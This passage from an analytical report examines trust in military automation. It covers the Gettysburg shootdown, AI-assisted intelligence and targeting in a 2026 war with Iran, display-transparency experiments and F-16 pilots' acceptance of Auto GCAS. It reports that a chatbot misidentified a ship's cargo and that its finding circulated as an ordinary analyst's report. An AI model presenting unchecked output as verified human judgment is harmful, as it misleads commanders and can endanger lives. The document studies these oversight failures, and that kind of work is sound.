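These are fair criticisms, but the summary does not mention IFF, Link 16 or Aegis. Anyone who read only that page would think the crew had misused equipment that worked properly.

### The finding against the captain

The investigators held the captain responsible for the decision to fire. They called it "neither reasonable nor prudent", and wrong given "the totality of information available" to him. They also wrote that he had little awareness of the situation, that his team could not help him regain it, and that earlier decisions, some of them beyond his control, had constrained him.

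Whether the evidence was "available" to the captain depends on whether that includes what other people knew. If Eyer's account is accurate, one sailor on the ship had recognised the jet's radar, another had earlier received its encrypted reply, and somebody on the carrier knew that it was friendly. None of this seems to have reached the captain in a form that he took in, so he could hardly have weighed it.

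The investigators faulted Hodges's judgment in the last minute, but they also found that he could have understood and reduced two earlier problems, the poor state of the equipment and the poor proficiency of the watch team. Sailors knew that the IFF failed often, yet those on duty did not know that it was failing that night, because nobody had properly reported the faults up the chain of command. A captain is responsible for making sure that such reports reach the people who need them. Hodges also knew about the re-tasked jets, so he had a particular reason to ask where they all were before he fired.

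Hodges left the ship in January 2025. TWZ and Air Force Times say the Navy relieved him, while Eyer says he handed over command without being formally relieved for cause. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted part of the blame. He wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk from the strike group's equipment and proficiency, and that an accurate assessment would have "inspired a questioning attitude". Officials say they took action against all the operators involved but refuse to publish the results, so outsiders can't tell whether the Navy penalised anyone for failing to report the broken IFF or for sending the ship to sea with faulty software.

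### Repairs, retraining and the state of Aegis

A senior Navy officer told reporters in December 2025 that the service had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown to correct Aegis deficiencies. Another officer said that more than 30 surface warships had taken part in sustained combat in the region, and that the fighting had exposed software problems that put crews at risk. He described the fleet as "on a path" to clearing the backlog, so the work was evidently unfinished a year after the shootdown.

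The Navy also started 15 training initiatives, led by its development centre for surface and mine warfare. The officers' quoted remarks do not describe the training, so it is unclear whether crews now practise with an IFF that fails without warning. This matters because an exercise in which the equipment always works would teach them the same false belief. Breaking Defense reports that the Navy has also created an Office of Warfighting Advantage to bring lessons from accidents into training. It quotes an official who said that 18,000 positions at sea were unfilled, which limits what any course can achieve.

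*Aegis Modernization Program*, the 2025 fiscal year review by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), concludes that one recent version of Aegis, ACB 16 CP 22-1, "is not currently operationally suitable" because of concerns about reliability and availability. Suitability means roughly whether a crew can keep the system working in service. DOT&E classified its separate assessment of whether this version can defeat an attack.

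DOT&E reports continuing problems with hardware reliability and software stability in both the Aegis display system and the SPY-1 radar, which it had recommended correcting the year before. In March 2025 testers took USS Chosin, a cruiser of Gettysburg's class, to sea with a different version of Aegis. Tracking exercises, some with a destroyer over the CEC network, revealed performance problems in both Aegis and CEC. Mechanical and electrical trouble aboard Chosin then cut the tests short.

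DOT&E does not discuss the shootdown or name the version Gettysburg was running, so its findings can't explain what failed that night. It also says it has too little data to judge the wider family of Aegis versions, and the Navy does not expect to finish testing them until fiscal year 2027. Still, crews rely partly on the displays and CEC to tell friends from enemies, and testers were having trouble with both three months after the accident. Telling a crew simply to have confidence in Aegis would be poor advice, at least for some versions.

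### Did the Navy teach this crew to doubt?

The Gettysburg incident does not fit easily with Kahn and colleagues' view that the Navy teaches its crews to favour human judgment over the system. The Navy found that the crew relied too heavily on their technology, and the 1991 manual had warned that this kind of equipment might well be malfunctioning.

One could argue that the crew simply failed to follow their training. The investigators found that key people had skipped steps that would have prevented the shots, and one badly prepared ship among more than 30 is little evidence of what the Navy teaches the others. The Navy also left the decision to a person, as Kahn and colleagues would predict. The investigators treat the choice to fire as the captain's, and nobody has suggested that Aegis fired by itself.

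Even so, the case shows how little general doubt can do. Several sailors on Gettysburg had good reason to distrust the IFF because they had seen it fail repeatedly, but the watch team did not know it was failing at that moment. Without that knowledge, a sceptical officer would have had to doubt equally every contact that did not answer the IFF, including the real cruise missiles, and so could not have defended the carrier.

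Having several people identify each track did not save the jet either. If Eyer's informants are right, at least two members of Gettysburg's team had evidence that it was friendly. They could have protected it only if they had told the captain in time and he had been prepared to stop and listen during an attack.

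## AI-assisted intelligence and targeting in the 2026 war with Iran

The crews of Vincennes, Gettysburg and the Patriot batteries knew they were looking at a machine's display. In the war with Iran that began in late February 2026, American forces also used AI at an earlier stage, to interpret intelligence and propose targets. The results could reach the people acting on them as lines in an ordinary document or database, with nothing to show that software had helped produce them.

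### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026 the US military came close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report circulated across the military. CNN's Lillis and Cohen (2026) described the incident in September, citing unnamed sources, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

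Ynetnews, an Israeli news site, retells CNN's account of how the mistake arose. An analyst at Special Operations Command took information about the ship's manifest, or cargo list, from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii and entered it into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other transmissions) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

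The military prepared to intercept the ship. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely and discovered that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They cancelled the operation when military aircraft were already in the air.

Ynetnews attributes all these preparations to four sources, but Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that four people said the military had moved towards an interception and only two said armed personnel were getting ready to board. One source said the report "almost started a war". That is a judgment about how China would have reacted, and Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* points out that too little evidence is public to tell whether a clash would have followed.

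The Pentagon and the Pacific command did not respond to CNN's questions. Nobody has published the ship's name or the exact date, and CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. CNN also could not determine which chatbot the analyst used, or whether it was a commercial or government product. The chatbot's access to classified intelligence perhaps makes a government system more likely, but that is only an inference. Knowing which kind it was might not help much in judging its reliability, since a former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones.

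Many outlets have repeated the story, but they all rely on CNN, so the repetition does not confirm it. Some have made it more dramatic. The headline of TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* describes a false report of nuclear arms on board, but the report was of components.

### How the machine's judgment came to look like an analyst's

Provenance is the record of where information came from and who, or what, drew a conclusion from it. The table shows how the judgment about the cargo passed from one reader to the next. The entries for the recipients and the boarding team are partly inferred, because CNN's sources did not describe the report's exact wording or the orders that followed.

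| Reader | What the reader had | Could the reader see that software had identified the cargo? |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst, reading the chatbot's answer | The manifest information and the answer | Yes, and the analyst could compare the two |
| The analyst, using AI to format the report | The finding and its new standard format | Yes, and could still have recorded it in the text |
| Officials who received the report | A document that looked like any other | Apparently not |
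| The boarding team and aircrews | Presumably orders based on the report | Probably not |
| Officials who made the late check | The report and, according to Perfil, the original data | Yes, once they had looked behind the report |

The analyst had the best chance of catching the mistake. TechRadar says it is unclear whether the analyst knew that the chatbot's interpretation was wrong. But the analyst did know that it came from a chatbot, and could have asked which item on the manifest supported it.

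The report's format seems to have mattered a great deal. Military readers rely on a standard report partly because they assume that an analyst has weighed the evidence behind it. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says that this report was formatted like any other and that commanders treated it as accurate. Yet no person had adequately analyzed the central question. Similarly, the label "F-14" on Vincennes's large screens did not show where the identification had come from.

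The commanders apparently did not know that they were following a machine. They trusted the analyst and the reporting system, so it would be misleading to call this automation bias. A hidden machine judgment could be more dangerous than an open one for this reason. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants were more willing to approve strikes based on information from human intelligence officers than from a decision-support system. If real commanders behave the same way, presenting a chatbot's conclusion as an analyst's makes them less cautious than they would have been had they known its source.

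If reports are labeled for AI use, the label has to be attached to the particular claim. A label on the whole report would soon mean very little, because analysts will use AI for grammar and layout even when the judgments are entirely their own. A note that a chatbot had identified the cargo, and that nobody had checked its answer against the manifest, would have given commanders a specific reason to delay. The evidence panel in the Navy's TADMUS prototype did something similar for a contact's identity.

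It is unclear how the officials who stopped the operation found the mistake. They may have learned that AI was involved and then examined the cargo data, or found a problem in the data and then traced it to the chatbot. If they started with the data, the same check could have caught a person's mistake, even without a label. Either way, the check worked, but it came very late. A cargo ship on a commercial voyage allows more time for checking than an incoming missile, so there was probably time to look at the manifest before any aircraft took off.

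CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before. They gave no count, so there is no way to estimate how often AI-assisted reports are wrong or how often someone catches the errors.

### Choosing targets in Iran

American officials have been open about using AI in the war. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as promising that the military was using "every tool of AI" against Iran. According to a summary in Particle News' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, spoke of "a variety of advanced AI tools" that helped pick targets and insisted that humans gave approval.

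The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reported that the opening air attack used tools made by Anthropic, an AI company, hours after President Trump announced that the government would stop using them. *AI on the battlefield* (Desmarais, 2026) explains that Anthropic had refused to remove its guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon cancelled its contract and turned to OpenAI. The military may therefore have used a different AI model after the opening strikes.

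According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Anthropic's model Claude ran inside Palantir's targeting software, the Maven Smart System, and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Air Force Times, citing The Washington Post, reports that the software produced hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours and helped the US hit more than 1,000 targets in that time. These figures count different things, namely suggested targets, sets of coordinates and targets hit. "Suggested" could mean that the software found an unknown site or that it moved an old database entry up a list. The figures also do not separate strikes by aircraft from strikes by ships.

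A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many people can check targets at once. If each target took one person half an hour (an invented figure), a thousand would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 63 people. A large headquarters could manage that, and its staff had presumably prepared many of the targets before the war. The pace alone therefore does not prove that targets went unchecked, but checking them at that pace would require many trained reviewers. The Wall Street Journal warned, in a report that The Decoder cites, that oversight of human review was underfunded.

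Under American doctrine, a human commander decides whether to strike a target and must distinguish military objects from civilian ones. A separate procedure, target vetting, checks whether the underlying intelligence is accurate, but it is optional. Cooper's assurance is therefore less informative than it sounds, because a commander can approve a strike by reading the database entry. If the entry is wrong, the approval adds no more protection than the Patriot crew's did when they fired on the Tornado.

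Shereshevsky raises a different concern that would remain even if every target were correctly identified. The law of war permits but does not require attacks on military targets, and armed forces have often held back partly because they could not find or strike everything. In his illustration, people might identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system might identify 50 in a day. Destruction could therefore increase even if every strike were lawful, though he says this argument is theoretical.

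### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American forces hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. The attack killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

The Decoder summarises a Los Angeles Times account of what went wrong. The US had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility before it became a school. An intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, but the tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets. People reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The main database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

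Record-keeping therefore failed in both cases. A machine's wrong judgment about the ship spread easily because it was in a trusted format, while an analyst's useful observation about the school was not passed on because it was in the wrong database.

Early suspicion for the school strike fell on the AI software. In March, former officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told Semafor that humans were responsible (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). By October, a Bloomberg investigation quoted in The Straits Times had found that Pentagon investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI.

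These accounts may be compatible. A planner who used the same database without any AI would have found the same military label, so the mistake could have happened without the software. AI could still have made the mistake harder to catch if people accepted the target because the software had proposed it, or assumed that the software would have flagged a school. People who accept the software's proposals too readily need more time and a duty to check the evidence, while people who expect it to warn them need to know which databases and images it can search.

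More automation might have helped. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and pass any mismatch to a person. This seems sensible, and it would be a much narrower job than proposing targets. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Project Maven, said commanders were responsible and had no excuse for failing to verify intelligence. He also called targeting a neglected career and said that as early as 2017 he could hardly find people to do it.

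It is unclear whether anyone did the optional vetting. One former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable that a commander would skip the vetting on the first day of a campaign, but that is an opinion about what should have happened.

The full inquiry would probably settle some of this. It began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By mid-October the Pentagon had not released the results. Officials told Bloomberg that the report had been all but complete for months, but a Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. Advisers to Hegseth planned to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing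 it. That requirement would not help much if the Pentagon kept describing the report as unfinished.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On 2 March the US lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait. Central Command blamed Kuwaiti air defences, and press reports blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18. The two accounts may be compatible, because a country's air defences can include its fighters, but a missile crew and a fighter pilot use very different equipment.

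The role of software in this incident may depend on whether a missile battery or a pilot fired. If a battery fired, the incident could resemble the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, which included a Tornado lost over the same region. Investigators would need to know how the battery's software had classified the jets, whether the crew had received IFF replies and which mode the battery was in. If a pilot fired, software may have had little to do with it. The pilot might have followed a ground controller's order, misread a radar contact or misidentified the jets by eye.

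Neither attribution is evidence that automated advice played a part. Showing that it did would require recordings of the shooter's displays, like the tapes from the Vincennes, and of any radio orders. Without them, the case shows that allies can still shoot down American aircraft, but not whether anyone trusted a machine too much or too little. The same caution applies to the F-16 lost near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, since the cause was under investigation.

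### Rules and training

In January 2026 Hegseth announced a strategy to make AI tools available to about three million military and civilian staff, at every level of classification. TechRadar reports that the department counted more than 1.3 million users of GenAI.mil, its own AI platform, within five months of launching it. Hegseth promised that the platform would let people "conduct deep research, format documents" and analyse video, according to The New Republic. These tasks are close to the two jobs that the analyst gave to AI in the case of the Chinese ship, though nobody has established that the analyst used GenAI.mil.

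Officials told CNN that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different AI tools under inconsistent instructions and safety standards, and that no single set of rules defines how to verify AI output before an operation relies on it. Individual units may well have good rules of their own, but when a report passes from one command to another, its readers may assume it went through a check that the writer's unit never required.

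A source familiar with military policy told CNN that there is "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop will prevent civilian deaths or friendly fire. Cooper's assurance that humans approve strikes does not address this, because the source was asking what those humans are supposed to check.

Ynetnews quotes several veterans of the intelligence agencies who said that AI increases the pressure to produce reports quickly, and that younger analysts who are used to these tools may trust them without enough scrutiny. A Wharton study of ordinary users, described by Defense One (2026), gives this some support. Participants spent less and less time checking a chatbot's results and relied on its judgment even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". If that happens to intelligence analysts too, a lecture on how chatbots make mistakes will not be enough. Analysts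 would need practice at tracing answers back to their sources, with some false answers included for them to find.

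## Experiments on what a submarine, drone or fighter display should show and recommend

An investigation into one shooting can't show how often the same crew followed good advice or rejected bad advice on other days. Experimenters can count both, because they decide in advance which advice will be wrong. They have done this with simulated submarine control rooms, displays for managing drones, and software that identifies targets for fighter pilots. Most participants were students, and a mistake in the drone experiments cost them at most part of a cash bonus, so the results are better evidence about how people read displays than about how crews behave under fire.

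### How much of the job to hand over

In *Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?* (2022), Tatasciore, Loft and colleagues simulated tracking the vessels around a submarine. Participants watched each vessel's position and heading, classified the vessel and marked the point where it would come closest to the submarine. The researchers compared software that recommended an action with more highly automated software that carried it out. They measured performance, workload and situation awareness, meaning how well people know what is going on around them. They also measured whether participants noticed when the automation failed, and how well participants then did the job by hand.

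They chose these measures because of a pattern in earlier research. As software does more, people tend to perform better and find the work easier, but they know less about the situation and do worse when they have to take over. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has further to fall. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, a meta-analysis on this question, pooled 18 experiments. The likely reason for the effect is that people who classify contacts themselves have to look at each one, while people who watch software do it can skip that step and so start from a poor picture when the software stops.

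Software that keeps running but gives wrong advice is also a harder problem for a crew than software that stops working, because somebody first has to notice the error. When software stops, the crew knows and needs only the skill to do the job by hand. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had the harder problem, since their display showed a clear but false answer.

Whether more automation is worth the risk depends on how often it fails and how much harm each mistake does. Suppose, with invented figures, that a team using recommendations classifies 95% of contacts correctly while the software works and 80% when it fails. A team using software that only organises the data gets 90% and 88%. The team with recommendations makes fewer mistakes overall unless the software fails on more than about 38% of contacts. But failures tend to come in confusing situations, so suppose that a mistake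 during a failure does ten times as much harm. If the software fails on a share *p* of contacts, the average harm per contact is

with recommendations: 0.05(1 − *p*) + 10 × 0.20*p*

with organised data only: 0.10(1 − *p*) + 10 × 0.12*p*

The two designs are equally safe when *p*, the share of contacts on which the software fails, is about 6%. A crew can rarely know whether that share is 2% or 10%, so it can rarely know which design is safer.

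*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared manual, partly automated and fully automated targeting in an aircraft. In the partly automated version, the computer found and identified the target and the pilot controlled weapon release. Both automated versions reduced errors in a tracking task, and people responded faster to a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. The paper concludes that performance alone is reason enough for pilots to keep the final decision. However, tracking and monitoring scores don't show whether a pilot would have stopped a wrong shot.

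### Choosing a drone with the software's reasons on screen

Other experiments kept the recommendation and varied how much of the reasoning people could see. Their displays mostly follow a scheme with three levels of transparency: the software's goal, the reasons for its advice, and the predicted result of following it.

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, asked participants to play an operator in charge of several kinds of uncrewed vehicle. For each mission, the software offered a recommended plan and a second choice. Every participant worked with three levels of transparency, which differed in how much of the software's reasoning was displayed. Participants chose better and trusted the software more when they saw more of its reasoning, and their workload and response time did not increase.

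Loft's laboratory at the University of Western Australia has since run a series of similar experiments, designed with advice from Australia's defence science agency. A student chooses between two vehicles by comparing their travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover them. Each mission gives these measures different weights, and conditions along the route, such as rain, raise or lower a vehicle's scores. Software called the Recommender calculates the scores and proposes Plan A, which the student can accept or reject in favour of Plan B. When the Recommender is wrong, it has left out a condition or miscalculated its effect.

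In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025), Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues ran two experiments of this kind, with advice that was wrong on 20% of missions. The low-transparency display showed only how the software had weighted the three measures. The high-transparency display also showed which vehicle the software rated better on each measure, which conditions it had taken into account, and how much it had added or subtracted for each. The researchers then pooled these results with those of four of their earlier experiments. The table compares the high-transparency display with the low one.

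| Measure | First experiment (73 students) | Second experiment (88 students) | All six experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting correct advice | 92%, up from 88% | Better | Better |
| Rejecting wrong advice | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Telling correct advice from wrong | No significant difference | No significant difference overall | Better |
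| Tendency to agree with the software | Stronger | No significant difference | Stronger |
| Time to reach a correct decision | No significant difference | Faster | Faster |
| Workload | Not measured separately | No significant difference | Lower |
| Trust | Not measured separately | No significant difference | Higher |

The 2025 experiments therefore only partly confirm the older results. Tatasciore and colleagues suspect the effect was weaker in the first experiment because students had a six-second preview of each mission and the two displays were mixed at random. The second experiment dropped both features, and its results were closer to the older ones.

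All the reliable improvement came from students accepting good advice more often. In every 100 missions, the software gives good advice on 80 and bad advice on 20. Students who accept 92% of the good advice instead of 88% make about three more correct choices, and they would have to accept bad advice 16 percentage points more often to cancel that gain. But if following bad advice did five times as much harm as rejecting good advice, as it might when the advice is to fire, a rise of about three points would cancel it. Each student saw only about ten pieces of bad advice with each display, so an experiment of this size could easily miss a rise that small.

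The researchers also let students decide when to see the full reasoning. The students chose it on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although it added no waiting time. In the second experiment, nearly a quarter never chose it. They asked for it more often on missions they had rated as difficult, but not significantly more often on missions labelled high-risk (40% against 37%). Their decisions were no more accurate with the choice than with either fixed display. Crews may therefore not press a "show reasons" button in an engagement that looks easy, as the approach of Flight 655 did to much of the Vincennes crew. However, the high-risk label only put more of the students' bonus at stake, and real danger might make people more curious.

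### Showing the facts without a recommendation

If reasons make people agree more readily, it might be safer to show the analysis and leave out the recommendation. The Navy's 1990s prototype tended toward this design. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested the idea with 142 students in the same drone task. One group saw no extra information, another saw the software's final score for each measure, and a third also saw how the software calculated each score. Every student did 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without. The recommendation was wrong on 17.5% of missions.

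Students chose the right vehicle 89% of the time with a recommendation and 85% without one. Somebody who accepted every recommendation would have scored 82.5%. Students did best, at 91%, when they had both a recommendation and extra information. Without a recommendation, the extra information made no significant difference.

The results gave some support to the worry about recommendations. Students were slightly better at judging whether the software's information was accurate when it made no recommendation (94% against 93%), which suggests that they examined it more closely. But this one-point gain was small compared with the four-point drop in correct choices. A test of whether recommendations changed the value of extra information found no significant effect, so the claim that information helps only alongside a recommendation is tentative. The software was also right more than four times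 in five, and software that is wrong half the time may not bring the same benefit.

Students took 14.2 seconds to make a correct decision with no extra information, 19.9 seconds with the final scores, and only 15.7 seconds with the full working. They also found the display with the full working less tiring than the one with only the final scores, and trusted it more. People who see only a final score have to redo the sum to check it, but with the full working they can look for a missing symbol or a wrong number. An explanation that leaves out the part people need to check can therefore take longer to use than a more detailed one.

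### When reasons help, mislead or waste time

Fighter pilots took part in a similar test with three displays. The simplest gave them text about a detected object and left them to classify it. The second added the software's suggested classification, and the fullest also graphed the sensor readings along with uncertain past values. The pilots took longer to decide with either display that included a suggestion, but they classified the most objects correctly and gave their highest trust ratings with the fullest one. A pilot in range of an enemy missile may not have the extra time it requires.

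Across these experiments, reasons seem to help when people can quickly check them against something the software did not produce. In the Australian task, a student can see rain on a vehicle's path on the map and notice that the rain symbol is missing from the software's graph. A student who looks only at the graph sees a neat calculation that supports the advice. When the recommendation is wrong, the display may even put its green "better" border around the wrong vehicle, because the border comes from the same faulty sum. The explanation then repeats the error in more detail and can make bad advice more persuasive.

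This comparison requires spare attention. Tatasciore and colleagues cite earlier findings that more transparent displays did not make up for the harm done by extra tasks or severe time pressure, both of which combat crews usually face.

Showing people the software's confidence has worked less well. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) gave participants advice that was wrong a quarter of the time and, for some of them, labelled it "somewhat" or "highly" confident. Showing the reasoning made people more accurate and faster, but the labels did not help. This may be because a confidence label shows people how much to doubt the advice but not where to look for the mistake. With another drone display, however, users performed better when it included information about uncertainty, according to *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), even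 though they seemed to find the display less usable.

*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) found the same weakness in confidence ratings with a different naval task. Students steered a simulated ship to avoid a collision, helped by software that recommended a turn and was right 87.5% of the time. In an earlier version of the experiment, students had followed the advice only 71% of the time. They usually followed it when it agreed with the collision rule they had learned, which was to turn right and pass behind the other ship (89%), but often ignored advice to turn left (63%). Ships passed more than twice as far apart when students followed the software.

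For the new version, Pharmer and colleagues changed the software to take the collision rules into account and told the students so beforehand. Students then followed the advice more and steered more safely. The researchers credit the explanation, but the comparison can't separate its effect from that of the software change, because people more easily accept advice that fits a rule they already believe in, even without an explanation. Explaining beforehand how the software works is still attractive for warships, because crews don't have to read the explanation during an attack.

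In the second experiment, showing half the students the software's confidence in each recommendation brought no benefit. Students also followed the advice less on harder problems, though the researchers had expected them to follow it more. The software made more errors on those problems, which seems to have made students less willing to rely on it. In both experiments, students' stated trust in the software was a fairly poor guide to how often they followed its advice.

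In the submarine periscope experiment reported in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, Carter, Loft and Visser (2024) gave 98 students software that identified a ship's type and heading from an image. It was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog, for an overall accuracy of 50%. Someone who knew only the overall figure would trust the software too little in clear weather and far too much in fog. The researchers concluded that meaningful communication helped people adjust their trust, but giving the software superficial human traits did not. This suggests that, on a combat display, a warning about the conditions in which the software fails would be more useful than its overall accuracy.

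### From students to crews

Professional crews might benefit more from these displays than students did. In both of the 2025 experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues, the fuller display had a clear advantage only late in the session. In the second experiment, students shown the full reasoning were no better at telling good advice from bad in the first block, but by the last block they were better by 0.6 of a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect. They were still learning when the experiment ended, so two and a half hours may be too short to test a display that an officer will use for years.

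After each mission, the students also learned from the computer whether the advice had been right. A ship's crew, by contrast, may follow hundreds of contacts without learning what many of them were. Gegoff and colleagues recommend repeating their experiment without this immediate feedback.

Professionals may also judge software differently. PsyPost's *study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes a simulation in which experienced fighter pilots watched four drones for errors and chose one to carry out a strike. Earlier research had suggested that one unreliable drone would reduce people's trust in all of them, but the pilots' trust in the others did not fall significantly. Tests with working professionals are also feasible in maritime research. For *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues recruited 34 nautical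 navigators to interpret the output of a system for avoiding collisions and groundings.

The rate of bad advice is harder to make realistic. The Australian students received bad advice on roughly one mission in five, often enough to keep them looking for mistakes. If a ship's software mislabelled one contact in a thousand, the crew might go months without seeing an error and would have much less reason to keep comparing the explanation with the map. Researchers would need far longer experiments, or records from ships at sea, to measure how crews cope with errors that rare.

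## Fighter pilots and software that flies the aircraft or advises when to shoot

The US Air Force has a record of how F-16 pilots' trust in one system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), developed over years of daily use, which short laboratory studies can't show. Auto GCAS takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, pulls it up and returns control to the pilot. It makes no weapons decisions, but it is probably the best-documented case of military pilots coming to trust automation in service, which makes it a useful comparison for newer software that flies in combat or advises a pilot to fire.

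### When Auto GCAS takes over

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or distracted, or because a hard turn has made them pass out. According to Air Force statistics cited in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The company developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory.

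The software predicts the aircraft's path from navigation data and the aircraft's known performance, then compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When the predicted path touches the terrain, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 G until it is clear, according to Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site.

An aircraft in a dive keeps losing height while it pulls up, so the system has to act before the last few feet. If the speed stays constant, the height lost in the pull-up is

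(v² ÷ g) × ln[(n − cos θ) ÷ (n − 1)]

where v is the speed, g the acceleration due to gravity, n the strength of the pull in G and θ the angle of the dive. At 450 knots and 5 G, this comes to about 70 feet from a 10-degree dive and about 2,100 feet from a 60-degree dive. The formula ignores the time needed to roll upright, but it shows why a fixed trigger height would work badly. At 2,000 feet, a 5-G pull would come too late in the steep dive, while in the shallow one it would interrupt a pilot who was in no danger.

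The designers gave the system three rules, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last, although it is the system's purpose. This order makes sense because pilots would soon switch off a system that kept interrupting them, and it would then be off when they needed it.

To apply the second rule, the designers had to find out when pilots consider a recovery premature. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, describe test flights in which pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached their own limit of comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, to show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The team used these flights to work out a "nuisance budget", the interval in which Auto GCAS has to act. It starts when pilots stop finding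 a recovery premature and ends at the last point when the aircraft's hardest pull-up would just clear the ground.

Pilots can also see a recovery coming. Two arrow-shaped marks on the head-up display, called chevrons, move closer together as the danger grows. If the system starts an unwanted pull-up, the pilot can override it with a switch.

### Three years of pilots' opinions

ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides that the Air Force cleared in 2017, describes "fierce resistance from the pilot community" to the system, despite its potential to save their lives. Joseph Lyons, the Air Force psychologist who led much of the research on trust in it, told Air University that pilots initially disliked the idea of software taking full control of their aircraft.

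Lyons and colleagues first surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The lack of false alarms increased the pilots' trust most. They had also seen the system work in tests and recognised its pull-up as one they would have flown. But test pilots know a new system unusually well, so their opinions were a poor guide to how ordinary squadrons would react.

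A larger study followed F-16 pilots from 2015 to 2018, at bases including Aviano in Italy and Osan and Kunsan in South Korea, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reported the first year's semi-structured interviews. The table gives the results for all three years, taken from *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021). The activation rate seems to be the share of pilots who had experienced an automatic recovery.

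| Year of study | Survey responses | Interviews | Trust in Auto GCAS | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 142 | 168 | Highly variable, "moderate at best" | About 10% |
| Second | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | About 20% |
| Third | 77 | 103 | Very high and universal | About 34% |

In the first year, pilots knew little about the system, and early errors made them uncertain about it. Some units flew with it switched off, or switched it off for formation flying. Technical explanations of the causes of the errors helped. Trust was also related to how well pilots thought the system performed, what benefits they saw in it, and how perfect they generally thought automation should be.

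Lyons considers the rescue of a student pilot the tipping point. The student was training with the Arizona Air National Guard when he passed out in a hard turn. Auto GCAS levelled the aircraft as he came round. "The next thing I remember is just waking up," he told Fighter Sweep. The head-up display recorded the whole event, and by the third year the video was famous among F-16 pilots.

A video like this matters because a pilot is far more likely to experience an unwanted recovery than a life-saving one. A former member of a test squadron told Fighter Sweep that its pilots had three nuisance recoveries in 1,000 hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 200 hours a year (an assumed figure) would have one about every 20 months. Most pilots will never need the system to save them, so from their own experience they might well see it mainly as an irritation.

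Nuisance recoveries remained a concern. In the second year pilots worried about a new cause of them, but by the third they understood it and knew a fix was coming. Pilots had particular trouble when attacking ground targets with the gun, which requires them to dive close to the terrain. According to Edwards Air Force Base, engineers had been adjusting the predictions and height margins since 2010 to reduce nuisance recoveries. Part of the growth in trust was probably justified, since the system was improving and pilots knew more about it.

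The results have weaknesses. The number of survey responses fell by nearly half, and the pilots who stopped answering may have been the ones who disliked the system. Lyons works for the laboratory that helped develop it. The study also mostly measured what pilots said about their trust. Lyons does not report how often they left the system on, which would be a better measure of reliance.

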